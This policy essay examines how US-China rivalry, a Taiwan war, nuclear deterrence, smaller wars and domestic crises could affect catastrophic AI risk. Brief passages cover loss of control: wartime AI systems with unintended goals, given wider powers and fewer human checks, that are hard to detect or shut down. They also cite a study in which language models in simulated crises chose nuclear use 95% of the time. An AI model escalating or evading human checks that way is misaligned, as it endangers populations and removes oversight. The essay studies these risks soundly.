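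The 2026 model also makes pausing look easier than it would be. It treats a paused project as completely safe, leaves out the problem of checking that the rival has paused, and ends when one side builds superintelligence. Either side can still win after pausing, so the "pause" is closer to slow and careful development than to a permanent ban. Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although they acknowledge that a party facing an election may have different priorities from the country as a whole.

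### How a shift in power can cause war

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is almost always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength. Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024) applies this idea to a period when AI makes technology advance very quickly.

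In a hypothetical example, two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to each (half of 100, minus 10). Next year, one of them will have new AI-designed weapons and a 90% chance of winning. Fighting will then be worth 80 to the stronger state and 0 to the weaker one. The stronger state won't settle for less than 80, so the weaker one can hope for 20 at most. It does better by attacking now, which is worth 40.

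Both states would prefer a deal in which the stronger one hands over 45 next year and keeps 55. But the stronger state will have no reason to keep its promise once it can get 80 by force, and the weaker state attacks because it knows this.

Peace is much easier to keep when power shifts slowly. If the weaker state's chance of winning fell only from 50% to 45%, fighting next year would still be worth 35 to it, and a concession worth 5 today would be enough to keep the peace. Compensating it for a sudden collapse in its position is much harder, because the things states care about most, such as territory and independence, are difficult to hand over in advance.

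Fearon also argued that states can fight because they have different information about who would win. AI could make this problem worse, because a rival's AI capabilities are much harder to assess than its missile silos, which spy satellites can count. A government might overestimate its own lead, or fear a breakthrough that its rival has not made.

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two ways this could end in war. In the first, as in the example, there is no peaceful arrangement that every side would have an interest in keeping. In the second, such an arrangement exists but the leaders do not reach it. They might misunderstand the new weapons, hold out for better terms or run out of time to negotiate an unfamiliar kind of deal. A dictator might also choose a war that is bad for the country but helps him stay in power.

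If a peaceful deal is already possible but leaders are missing it, better information and earlier negotiations may be enough. If no such deal is possible, someone has to change that, for example by finding a way to enforce promises. Cotton-Barratt suggests that trusted AI systems might one day inspect weapons or judge whether a state has broken a treaty, but he expects the danger to come before such systems are ready. He thinks it is probably simpler to help leaders find a deal that is already possible, and proposes early agreements to share power over AI as well as its economic benefits.

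He also thinks that a lasting slowdown in AI would make war less likely, but he is less sure about a temporary pause. If research continued in secret during the pause or sped up sharply after it, power could shift even more suddenly. The 2026 race model cannot represent this danger because each state in it makes only one choice.

### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

There are good reasons to doubt that the United States or China would go to war to stop the other's AI development. Both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over data centres that seem harmless. Many leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's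 AI improving itself very quickly.

The danger may be greatest if AI progresses at a moderate speed. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that China might not notice a very fast American breakthrough until it was too late to respond, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. Progress over months or years could frighten China while leaving it time to act.

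A government could also try sabotage instead of open war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states expect their rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI. That expectation might discourage such attempts, but it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large, well-defended project, and a failed attack might start a wider conflict. Taiwan's large share of the world's advanced chip production makes a crisis more likely to spread.

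### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons make the commitment problem less dangerous. In the example above, if each side lost 60 by fighting instead of 10, attacking today would be worth −10 to the weaker state, so that state would do better to accept even a very bad settlement. Nuclear-armed states can therefore tolerate large shifts in power, as long as each can still retaliate after an attack. If AI took away that ability, the incentive to attack early would return.

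Fearon doubts that it will. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state would need either to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single attack or to build an almost perfect defence against them. The attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden store at about the same time, and could never rehearse the attack, so even a very intelligent AI could not be sure it would work.

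Suppose the target has 200 separate weapons, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%. With a 99.9% chance for each weapon, it rises to 82%, which still leaves almost a one in five chance of losing a city. But the chances might not be independent, because a cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders could disable many weapons at once. Fearon answers that states can keep such systems separate from outside networks and protect the remaining links with strong encryption and printed codes.

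The defender can also use decoys or choose at random where its forces go. Even if AI let an attacker track submarines throughout the oceans, the attacker would still have trouble reaching submarines in Lake Baikal or Lake Superior. A desperate state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's cities. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a warhead across an ocean.

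Others expect AI to overcome such countermeasures. Amadori and colleagues describe a scenario in which robot factories produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. A commentator for the Lowy Institute argues that deterrence will not stabilise the race, because states may consider losing their sovereignty worse than mutual destruction. Rendall and colleagues also object to Fearon's argument that superintelligence is too poorly defined to discuss usefully. They argue that a danger can be hard to imagine and still be likely.

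Fearon has the better argument about the next several years, because building and deploying new weapons takes time even if an AI can design them quickly. His case is weaker for an AI that can do things nobody has thought of, and he accepts that countermeasures would not work against one that could control people's minds. He also says he has no considered view on whether AI systems could themselves become a threat.

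Deterrence can also fail before anyone has a weapon that defeats it. A government that wrongly believes its forces are vulnerable may put them on higher alert or fire early in a crisis. In an interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and his co-author warn that very fast AI progress could create "windows of vulnerability" before states adapt. Even Fearon expects states to respond to such fears with new weapons, which could create new dangers.

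### Faster decisions

AI could also leave leaders less time to think. If one country's forces can find and hit targets within minutes, its rival may feel it has to automate its response. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal most to a weaker state that is falling further behind.

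In a King's College London study, language models in simulated international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic threats. Even if only a human could order a launch, people could make worse decisions because they trusted an AI's faulty warning. AI could also help leaders sort out contradictory reports or spot a false alarm, if it was reliable and they knew when to trust it.

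Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the 2025 volume, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before very advanced AI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. She suggests that a faster and more open race could reduce the chance of miscalculation. Yet in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks with safety when they know more about a rival's progress. Both could be right, because openness about capabilities could make war less likely and an AI accident more likely, unless the states also agree on safety rules.

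### Three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues combine these arguments into a case against an American race to superintelligence. The United States might lose the race or start a war, or humanity might lose control of the AI, in which case it would not matter which country had built it. Arms races have always carried the first two risks, but the third is new because a nuclear weapon has no goals of its own and cannot resist its owner.

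A race could increase this risk in several ways besides the cuts in safety that Armstrong and colleagues modelled. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice problems, and distrust makes it harder for researchers in rival countries to work together. The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly believing that a dangerous system was safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

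Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control is a reason to race. In his view, a comfortable lead would let the United States use some of that time to make AI safer and negotiate with China from a position of strength. The 2013 model partly supports this, because in it a leader with a bigger lead takes fewer risks when everyone's capability is public. But a race may not produce a big lead, and China would have reasons to close the gap. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China would wait peacefully while the United States gained such an advantage, or that American leaders would use it for safety.

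The case for racing also depends on China racing, which Rendall and colleagues think is far from clear. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and little public sign that China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed some advanced Nvidia chips to be sold to China. If American companies and officials are exaggerating the race, acting on their claims could bring about the race they describe.

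States can sometimes help a rival be safer without giving up their own advantage. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither government wanted the other to lose control of a warhead. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same is true of methods for controlling AI, so a country should share them even if its rival does not. The comparison is imperfect, because a method that makes AI more obedient can also make it more useful to an army, while a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

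### What happened in 2026

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments should hold talks about it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). These would be the first official AI talks between the United States and China under the Trump administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

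In September, before Xi visited Washington, the heads of two leading American AI companies called for more caution. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and put national security at risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed his company's development and said that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and played down the need to slow (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)).

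Trump had asked American companies not to slow down, and before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Xi was more cautious in public and said AI should always remain under human control. His position is compatible with rapid development, and neither government adopted the companies' call to slow down.

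The summit still produced some agreements. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list, includes the following:

- a dialogue between the two governments on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November;
- a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents;
- a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

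The American and Chinese accounts of the dialogue and the incident channel are almost the same, but the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). This suggests that both governments accepted the same basic commitments.

The commitments are modest. The Chinese list contains no limit on the power of AI systems, no shared safety tests and no inspections. It also doesn't define an AI incident, so each government could decide whether an escaped system or a cyberattack was serious enough to report. The military memorandum was still a plan. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* described the summit as short on breakthroughs.

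The Chinese list also contains no commitment to keep humans in charge of military decisions, although Xi and President Biden had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a commitment is relatively easy to make, because neither side wants a machine to start a war by mistake. It is much harder to verify, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether an officer is deciding or just approving a computer's recommendation. It also would not slow the development of more capable AI.

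These events partly support the idea that rivalry makes AI less safe. Amodei referred to competition with China while slowing down, and Trump did so while arguing against slowing down. But two companies slowed down despite the rivalry, so competition did not force everyone to go as fast as possible. The race models help explain why the governments behaved differently. Some company leaders considered a catastrophe likely or bad enough to justify a delay, while Trump repeatedly dismissed the danger and had much more influence over national policy.

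It is harder to say whether better relations made the agreements possible. The two leaders also agreed on a $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction at the September summit, and both governments described their aim as "strategic stability". The AI agreements may have depended on these friendlier relations, or the leaders may have wanted them anyway because an AI accident could harm both countries. Kreps told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

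### Can a crisis help?

A frightening event could change leaders' minds. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up their direct line of communication and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. In terms of the 2026 model, a serious but limited AI accident might make leaders regard a catastrophe as so much worse that a pause became their best choice.

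The Cuban example is weaker than it seems. The two governments had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958, so the crisis may have sped up an agreement that was already possible. They also kept building weapons, and the world's nuclear stockpile grew until 1986. A crisis that ended in nuclear war would not have produced any treaties, so looking only at crises that people survived makes crises seem more useful than they are.

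Even a crisis that leads to a good agreement may not be worth the danger. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, and a crisis would lower it to 15% for those who got through it, but would itself have a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. The total risk with the crisis is

*5% + 0.95 × 15% = 19.25%*

which is barely lower than before. An AI accident might also have the opposite effect. If each government blamed the other for it, or if an accident revealed how powerful a rival's system had become, leaders might decide to race harder. The result would probably depend on whether they already had a way to establish what had happened, and the incident channel agreed in September could help with that if both governments use it.

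## What would an actual war do to AI development and its safety?

A war over Taiwan would almost certainly slow AI development, because the island makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It could also make AI less safe, since governments at war might take control of AI laboratories, work in secret and accept risks they would refuse in peacetime. The net effect depends mainly on how close developers are to dangerous systems and how they use the extra time. Smaller wars would have less effect on chip supplies, but they could spread AI weapons or draw in the great powers.

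### Chips from Taiwan

Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips but do not make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by CNAS, a Washington think tank. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* says factories in Taiwan produce the same share of advanced AI logic chips, which do the calculations. Taiwan's foreign minister says the island also makes about 90% of the servers that run AI (ABC Color's *Taiwán es "indispensable" para las ambiciones de EE.UU. en IA* (2026)). He was trying to persuade Americans that they need Taiwan, but his figure for chips agrees with the other two.

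An AI chip also needs fast memory, which comes mainly from two South Korean companies and the American company Micron. These companies could not make up for the loss if Taiwan stopped production, because TSMC's packaging process joins memory and logic in nearly every major AI chip.

TSMC already makes chips in Arizona, but not with the more advanced process it uses for the latest Nvidia and Google designs. By July 2026, it had raised its planned American investment to $265 billion (Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026)). A groundbreaking ceremony for the Arizona expansion was due on 4 December (The Straits Times' *Nvidia fallout hastens global investor exodus from TSMC shares* (2026)). CNAS says a new factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Customers had booked all the output of one Arizona factory before construction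 started.

Estimates of how long the world would take to recover from losing Taiwan's factories vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. These estimates measure different things, since a competitor could learn to make a comparable chip long before it could match TSMC's output. The longer estimate also allows for the loss of Taiwanese suppliers and engineers. The Stimson Center thinks the United States would probably need decades to develop similar advantages.

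A delay of several years in AI development seems more likely than either extreme. AI companies could outbid phone makers for the remaining chip factory capacity, as they have done before, but the industry would still have to build more factories.

A blockade might do less lasting damage than an invasion. It would stop TSMC from exporting chips and importing fuel and materials, but the factories might survive and restart afterwards. In an invasion, one side would probably destroy many of the factories. China would also struggle to run any it captured, because much of TSMC's advantage lies in what its engineers know.

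The economic damage could also slow AI by reducing the money available for it. Vision of Humanity, a website on peace and conflict data, estimates that a blockade would cut world output by 2.8% in the first year, China's by 7% and Taiwan's by nearly 40%. A 2022 report by the American semiconductor industry forecast an 11% fall in US output if Taiwanese chips stopped arriving, according to TechSpot.

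### What existing data centres could still do

Chips that companies had already installed would keep working. Older chips are still useful. Renting Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, and Meta has decided to run some older data centres for longer because it cannot buy enough new equipment.

A war would mainly stop the growth in computing power. CNAS reports that production of AI computing power is more than tripling each year. If it triples exactly, this year's chips account for two-thirds of all AI computing power ever produced. The table shows what would happen if a war cut production to a tenth of this year's level and held it there. It counts computing power in units of this year's production and assumes that no chips wear out.

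| Years after the war begins | Total without a war | Total with a war | War total as a share of the peacetime total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 36% |
| 2 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 13% |
| 3 | 40.5 | 1.8 | 4% |

Peacetime production may not keep tripling, because chip factories are already near their limits. If it doubled each year instead, the war total after three years would still be only 12% of the peacetime total.

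AI research would slow by much less than the table suggests. Companies use a lot of their computing power to serve customers, and a government could make them use it for research instead. A company that raised the share of its computing power used for research from a quarter to three-quarters would triple the amount, which equals a year of normal growth.

Researchers could also find ways to do more with the same chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined past improvements in AI methods and asked how many of them could have been developed under various limits on computing power. It concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically. However, it studied improvements that had already been found. With fewer chips, researchers could have run fewer experiments and might have taken longer to find them.

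The cut-off would therefore have a small effect at first and a large one after two or three years. If dangerous AI is only a year away, losing Taiwan's chips would probably slow development too late to prevent it.

### Who would be ahead?

The United States has much more AI computing power than China, and a war could reduce that lead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an invasion of Taiwan to harm Western AI much more than Chinese AI, and think it could give China a decisive advantage. The forum post presents this outcome as less certain, because China also relies on Taiwan. The United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, and it would still have the Arizona factory and whatever Intel could produce.

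China may be reducing its dependence on Taiwan. In September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reported that Chinese regulators were considering a ban on local companies using foreign factories for their advanced chips. This could also make war more likely, because China would have less to lose if its companies no longer needed Taiwan's chips. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the long-standing idea of a "silicon shield", in which Taiwan's importance to the chip industry discourages China from attacking.

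Suppose American companies start with 10 units of computing power and Chinese companies with 1. During a war, American factories add 0.5 units a year, while Chinese factories add 0.5 in the first year, 1 in the second and 2 in the third. After three years, the American companies have 11.5 units and the Chinese companies 4.5, so the Americans have about 2.6 times as much computing power, down from 10 times. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters so much how fast each country can expand its own production.

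A smaller lead could make AI more dangerous even though both countries would be developing it more slowly. In the 2013 race model, a leader that knows its rival is close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. The lead could also shrink without any destruction. China might impose a blockade and lift it only if the United States loosened its export controls or allowed access to TSMC's technology.

### Wartime control of laboratories

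Governments already have some of the legal powers they would need to direct AI companies during a war. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other customers. A president could use it to reserve computing power for the military without the government owning any data centres. The law can also be used to promote safety. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used it to make AI developers report the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked the executive order in 2025.

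Taking over a company outright is harder. During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to. Congress could grant that authority in a larger war. Chinese law already requires organisations to assist with intelligence work and lets the state requisition civilian property when it mobilises for war.

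State control could make AI safer in some ways. It could end the commercial race within a country, and military security would make AI systems harder for spies to steal. But state control would also mean more secrecy. Chinese organisations stopped submitting supercomputers to the Top500, a public ranking, in 2022, probably because earlier announcements had led to American sanctions (*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025)). In a war, independent researchers would probably lose access to the most capable AI systems, and security rules would exclude many foreign-born scientists. The United States and China might also stop using the AI incident-reporting channel they agreed in September 2026.

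Much would depend on whether leaders thought AI could decide the war. The forum post predicts that if they did, there would be attacks on chip factories and data centres, secret national projects, assassinations and little opportunity for safety research. It also argues that a war could start over Taiwan itself, before either government took very powerful AI seriously. This second scenario has become less likely now that Trump and Xi have negotiated directly about AI.

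### How the Manhattan Project treated technical risk

In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the American atomic bomb met in Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen in the air undergo fusion. If the reaction sustained itself, it could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell his superior in person. Hans Bethe soon calculated that such a spread was extremely unlikely.

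Teller and two colleagues wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946, after the United States had already exploded several atomic bombs. They compared the energy nitrogen fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were larger at every temperature they considered, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and there was little experimental evidence.

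Even during a world war, the scientists building the atomic bomb stopped to check whether it could destroy the world. But the check took little time, and the answer allowed the project to continue. Nobody knows what the army would have done if the answer had been less reassuring. The people who judged the danger were also building the bomb, and they worked in secret. AI developers would find such a check much harder, because they have no equations that predict how a very capable AI system will behave.

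Secrecy also created dangers. Workers at the project's uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, knew so little about their material that they did not realise storing too much of it together was dangerous. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the problem on a visit, and Richard Feynman went to inspect the plant. Feynman later recalled that officers hesitated to let him explain the physics to the staff. They agreed after he passed on a warning that Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, could not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety. The staff then redesigned the plant. A secret AI project could have a similar problem if soldiers used a system without knowing which behaviour its developers considered dangerous.

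### When a delay would help

A delay makes AI safer only if people eventually build it under better conditions. Suppose very powerful AI would have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if there were no war. If it arrives after a war, and researchers have used the extra years well, the chance falls to 10%. If a government builds it during the war in a secret crash programme, the chance rises to 30%. With *p* as the probability that AI arrives during the war,

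*risk with a war = 30% × p + 10% × (1 − p)*

The war then lowers the risk from AI only if *p* is below 25%. If hostility after the war cancelled most of the benefit of the delay, leaving the later risk at 14%, *p* would have to be below about 6%. Neither calculation includes the people the war would kill, the risk of nuclear escalation, or new weapons a desperate government might use.

The delay is most likely to help if dangerous AI is still many years away, the war is short, and safety researchers keep their computing power. They might lose it, because they would be competing with the military for scarce chips. The end of the war could also be dangerous, since new factories, combined with methods that had improved for several years, might produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Given how fast AI is advancing and how much computing power companies already have, a Taiwan war seems more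 likely to increase the risk from AI than to reduce it. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away could reasonably disagree.

### Could smaller wars matter as much?

Most research on AI and war concerns conflict between great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) question the assumption that other wars matter much less as a source of catastrophic risk, and ask whether they could be at least a tenth as important. They consider whether smaller wars make great power war more likely, and whether they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism and from loss of control over AI.

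They give two formulas for the first hypothesis. One follows a particular war as it draws in great powers:

*risk of great power war = rate of smaller wars × involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)*

- The *rate of smaller wars* is how often wars occur that could plausibly attract great powers, for example because of their location or alliances.
- *Involvement* is the chance that great powers support opposing sides, whether with weapons, advisers or troops.
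- *Escalation* is the chance that this support pushes them towards fighting each other directly, perhaps after an accidental clash.
- *De-escalation* is the chance that leaders defuse the confrontation, so 1 minus this figure is the chance that they fail.

Suppose five such wars begin each year, great powers take opposing sides in 30% of them, 10% of those lead to a dangerous confrontation, and leaders defuse 95% of the confrontations. That gives 5 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0075 great power wars a year, or about one every 133 years. If leaders defused only 90%, the risk would double. The formula gives the expected number of great power wars over a period, because it multiplies by the rate of smaller wars, though Kempkey and colleagues describe the result as the probability of a great power war given a smaller one.

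Historical data narrow these inputs only a little. States joined their allies' wars in 23–30% of cases when researchers counted every treaty obligation, but in about 75% when they counted only situations a treaty specifically covered. In 41.4% of 58 cases where a great power had committed itself to defending an ally, the adversary escalated anyway. That figure cannot be used directly in the formula, because an attack on the ally does not always lead to a great power war.

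The other formula covers the way many smaller wars could damage relations between great powers in general:

*risk of great power war = instability effect × rate of great power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war*

The *rate of great power crises* is how often serious confrontations would occur if smaller wars had no influence. The last term is the chance that such a crisis turns into armed conflict. The *instability effect* is a multiplier that equals 1 if smaller wars make no difference. If great powers had one crisis every five years and 5% of crises led to war, the annual risk would be 1%. An instability effect of 1.2 would raise it to 1.2%.

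Kempkey and colleagues divide the instability effect into a political part and a military one. Politically, a small war can change alliances, as when military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russia. AI-generated disinformation can also make it harder for rivals to agree on what happened. Militarily, a war lets countries test AI weapons in combat, and rivals may then feel they have to match those weapons.

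### Why did Cold War proxy wars not escalate?

The Cold War is the main evidence against the first hypothesis. The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in dozens of wars but never fought each other directly. If there were 40 such wars and each had a 7% chance of escalating, the chance of avoiding escalation every time would be only about 5%, so the true chance per war was probably lower than 7%.

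Kempkey and colleagues reply that leaders were managing a high level of danger. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984. Leaders usually had hours to decide, they could communicate with each other, and both sides understood where the nuclear limits were. AI could remove some of these protections by speeding up decisions and spreading false information, although it could also improve early warning.

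The historical record may also be less reassuring than they say. They treat the Korean War as a conflict that stopped short of a great power war. But Chinese and American troops fought each other there, so if China already counted as a great power, at least one smaller war did escalate into a great power war.

They conclude that smaller wars probably make great power war more likely as AI improves, though perhaps only slightly. They are almost certain that these wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. It is much less clear that this raises the risk of great power war. In Ukraine, cheap drones have inflicted extremely heavy losses on large armoured attacks, and an advantage for defenders could discourage war.

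### Terrorism and loss of control

For terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula:

*expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × severity*

War zones give armed groups practical experience that they could not get from software alone. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels have also reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion for drone training, but most of the growth in attacks came earlier. Both cases involve the spread of human skill rather than advanced AI. The paper also covers AI that helps people plan attacks and AI that helps separate groups work together, and presents the second with the least confidence.

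Kempkey and colleagues think an increase in smaller wars would probably raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, mainly by making attacks more likely to succeed. Their evidence is much stronger for ordinary attacks than for catastrophic ones. Killing very large numbers of people would still require materials and organisation that experience with drones does not provide.

They call loss of control the most speculative of the three hypotheses and give no formula for it. They describe three ways a smaller war could make it worse:

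- *Pressure to deploy.* A government that is losing might use an AI system before testing it properly. But it might also avoid unpredictable systems, since a failure in battle could be disastrous.
- *Wider powers.* A state short of officials and officers might let AI handle intelligence or issue commands. If the system had goals its operators did not intend, it would have more information and fewer people checking it.
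- *Harder detection.* Outsiders may not know what is happening in a war zone, be able to tell whether an AI system caused a failure, or have the access needed to shut it down. Satellite images and AI monitoring could make some failures easier to notice.

### What Kempkey and colleagues establish

Kempkey and colleagues find little support for dismissing smaller wars under the first two hypotheses, and they recommend more research on the third. Their probabilities concern the direction of each effect, not its size, so the increase in successful attacks that they call "highly likely" could still be tiny.

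The paper also gives no estimate of the risk from great power war, so it cannot show whether the risk from smaller wars is within a factor of ten of that. If great power war added 1 percentage point to existential risk, smaller wars would have to add at least 0.1 of a point to meet that standard. An effect of 0.001 of a point would be in the predicted direction but a hundred times too small. The paper gives good reasons to investigate the question, but its conclusion that the burden of proof should shift to sceptics goes further than its evidence.

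The paper identifies five variables that could affect several kinds of risk at once:

| Variable | How it could increase risk |
|---|---|
| Quality of information | False reports make it harder for rivals to trust each other and end a crisis |
| Time for decisions | Automated weapons force leaders to respond before they understand what has happened |
| Great powers' perception of threats | Fear of losing influence leads them to intervene |
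| Spread of capabilities | Weapons and skills reach armed groups and rival states |
| Erosion of norms | Repeated use makes autonomous weapons or attacks through proxies seem acceptable |

Kempkey and colleagues suggest working on these five risk factors first, because an improvement in one could reduce several risks. They show in detail how all five affect great power war, but say much less about their links to terrorism and loss of control. As with other risk factors, the effects overlap, so they cannot simply be added up. For example, the spread of AI weapons contributes to both arms races and terrorism.

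All the paper's conclusions depend on smaller states and armed groups obtaining capable AI. This looks plausible, since Chinese companies release powerful models that anyone can download, and the best American models are generally thought to be only months ahead. Running many copies still takes a lot of computing power, so a chip shortage caused by a war over Taiwan could slow AI's spread.

### AI in current wars

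Ukraine provides the clearest evidence of how armies use AI. In 2024, Ukraine's Avengers system was identifying about 12,000 Russian targets a week from drone footage. Some Russian Lancet attack drones carry small Nvidia computers that help them recognise a target at the end of their flight. By 2025, Ukrainian operators could choose a target and let a group of drones coordinate the attack among themselves. According to Kempkey and colleagues, analysts have not yet seen swarms choose and attack targets in combat without any human input.

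These systems are much narrower than the AI that people worry about losing control of, so they provide little direct evidence about that danger. But they show why armies give machines more independence. For example, a drone that can recognise its target can continue after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. Each step towards independence can make military sense while leaving people with less control.

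The technology has also spread quickly between countries. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and Russia uses Iranian designs. The United States captured one of Iran's Shahed drones, copied it and deployed its own version in the Middle East.

The Iran war has shown that a conflict far from Taiwan can threaten chip production. Bloomberg's *Iran War Chokepoints Begin to Cast Doubt on Global Chip Supply* (March 2026) reported growing concern that the fighting would cut off supplies for chipmakers and raise the cost of electricity in Taiwan. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, and the Gulf is a major source of natural gas and of helium, which chipmakers use. TSMC and Taiwanese officials said they could cope. By December, analysts' forecasts of TSMC's earnings had nearly doubled in a year (The Straits Times), so the war had evidently not caused a lasting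 collapse in production.

Power supplies could be a weak point for data centres too. Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukraine's power stations and electricity grid since 2022. A large data centre needs constant electricity, and its backup generators need fuel, so an enemy could shut it down without hitting the building. If either side in a war over Taiwan attacked the other's electricity grid, the war could therefore reduce companies' existing computing power as well as their supply of new chips.

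## What would a political crisis inside the United States or China do to AI risk?

A political crisis inside the United States or China would probably affect AI risk more by changing who controls AI than by destroying it. Civil war is unlikely in either country. A crisis is more likely to weaken the checks on people in power, which could make it easier for a small group to use AI to take over the state.

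The United States and China matter more than other countries because they contain nearly all the leading AI laboratories, the officials who regulate them, and most of the hardware. In early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and China had 15%. AI companies could carry on almost unaffected if Brazil's government collapsed, but if the American government did, nobody else would have the authority to inspect American AI companies or hold them to a treaty.

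### What an American collapse could do

Two days after rioters attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, Cullen O'Keefe (2021), in *EA and the Possible Decline of the US*, asked what would follow if the country collapsed, broke up or changed radically. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.) O'Keefe thought this unlikely in the foreseeable future but put the chance at more than 0.5% within 50 years. He listed several possible effects on AI:

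- Fighting or disorder could destroy laboratories or make it impossible for them to work.
- Someone could seize a laboratory or its equipment, or a new regime could pass laws that made it easier to coerce AI companies or take them over.
- Other countries could become more likely to develop very advanced AI first.
- In the more distant future, armies might use unsafe AI in the conflict.

These effects would not all make AI more dangerous. Damage to laboratories would delay harmful AI along with useful AI, and a change in which country leads could be good or bad depending on who took over. Seizure of AI systems is the most worrying, because they would keep working for people who might have just broken the law to get them.

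Much also depends on how the country broke up. The commenter Larks doubted that a peaceful split, such as California leaving by agreement, would threaten the laboratories at all. O'Keefe agreed that peaceful cases were probably less important. He was most concerned about a fast and severe collapse like the Soviet Union's, which could leave nuclear weapons insecure or trigger a war between great powers.

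David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, replied that even the worst case would probably take decades, and that other countries would take over much of what the United States does now. He thought humanity was highly likely to be fine even after a severe collapse. In his view, preventing one might be as important as preventing another pandemic like COVID-19, but less important than many other long-term causes.

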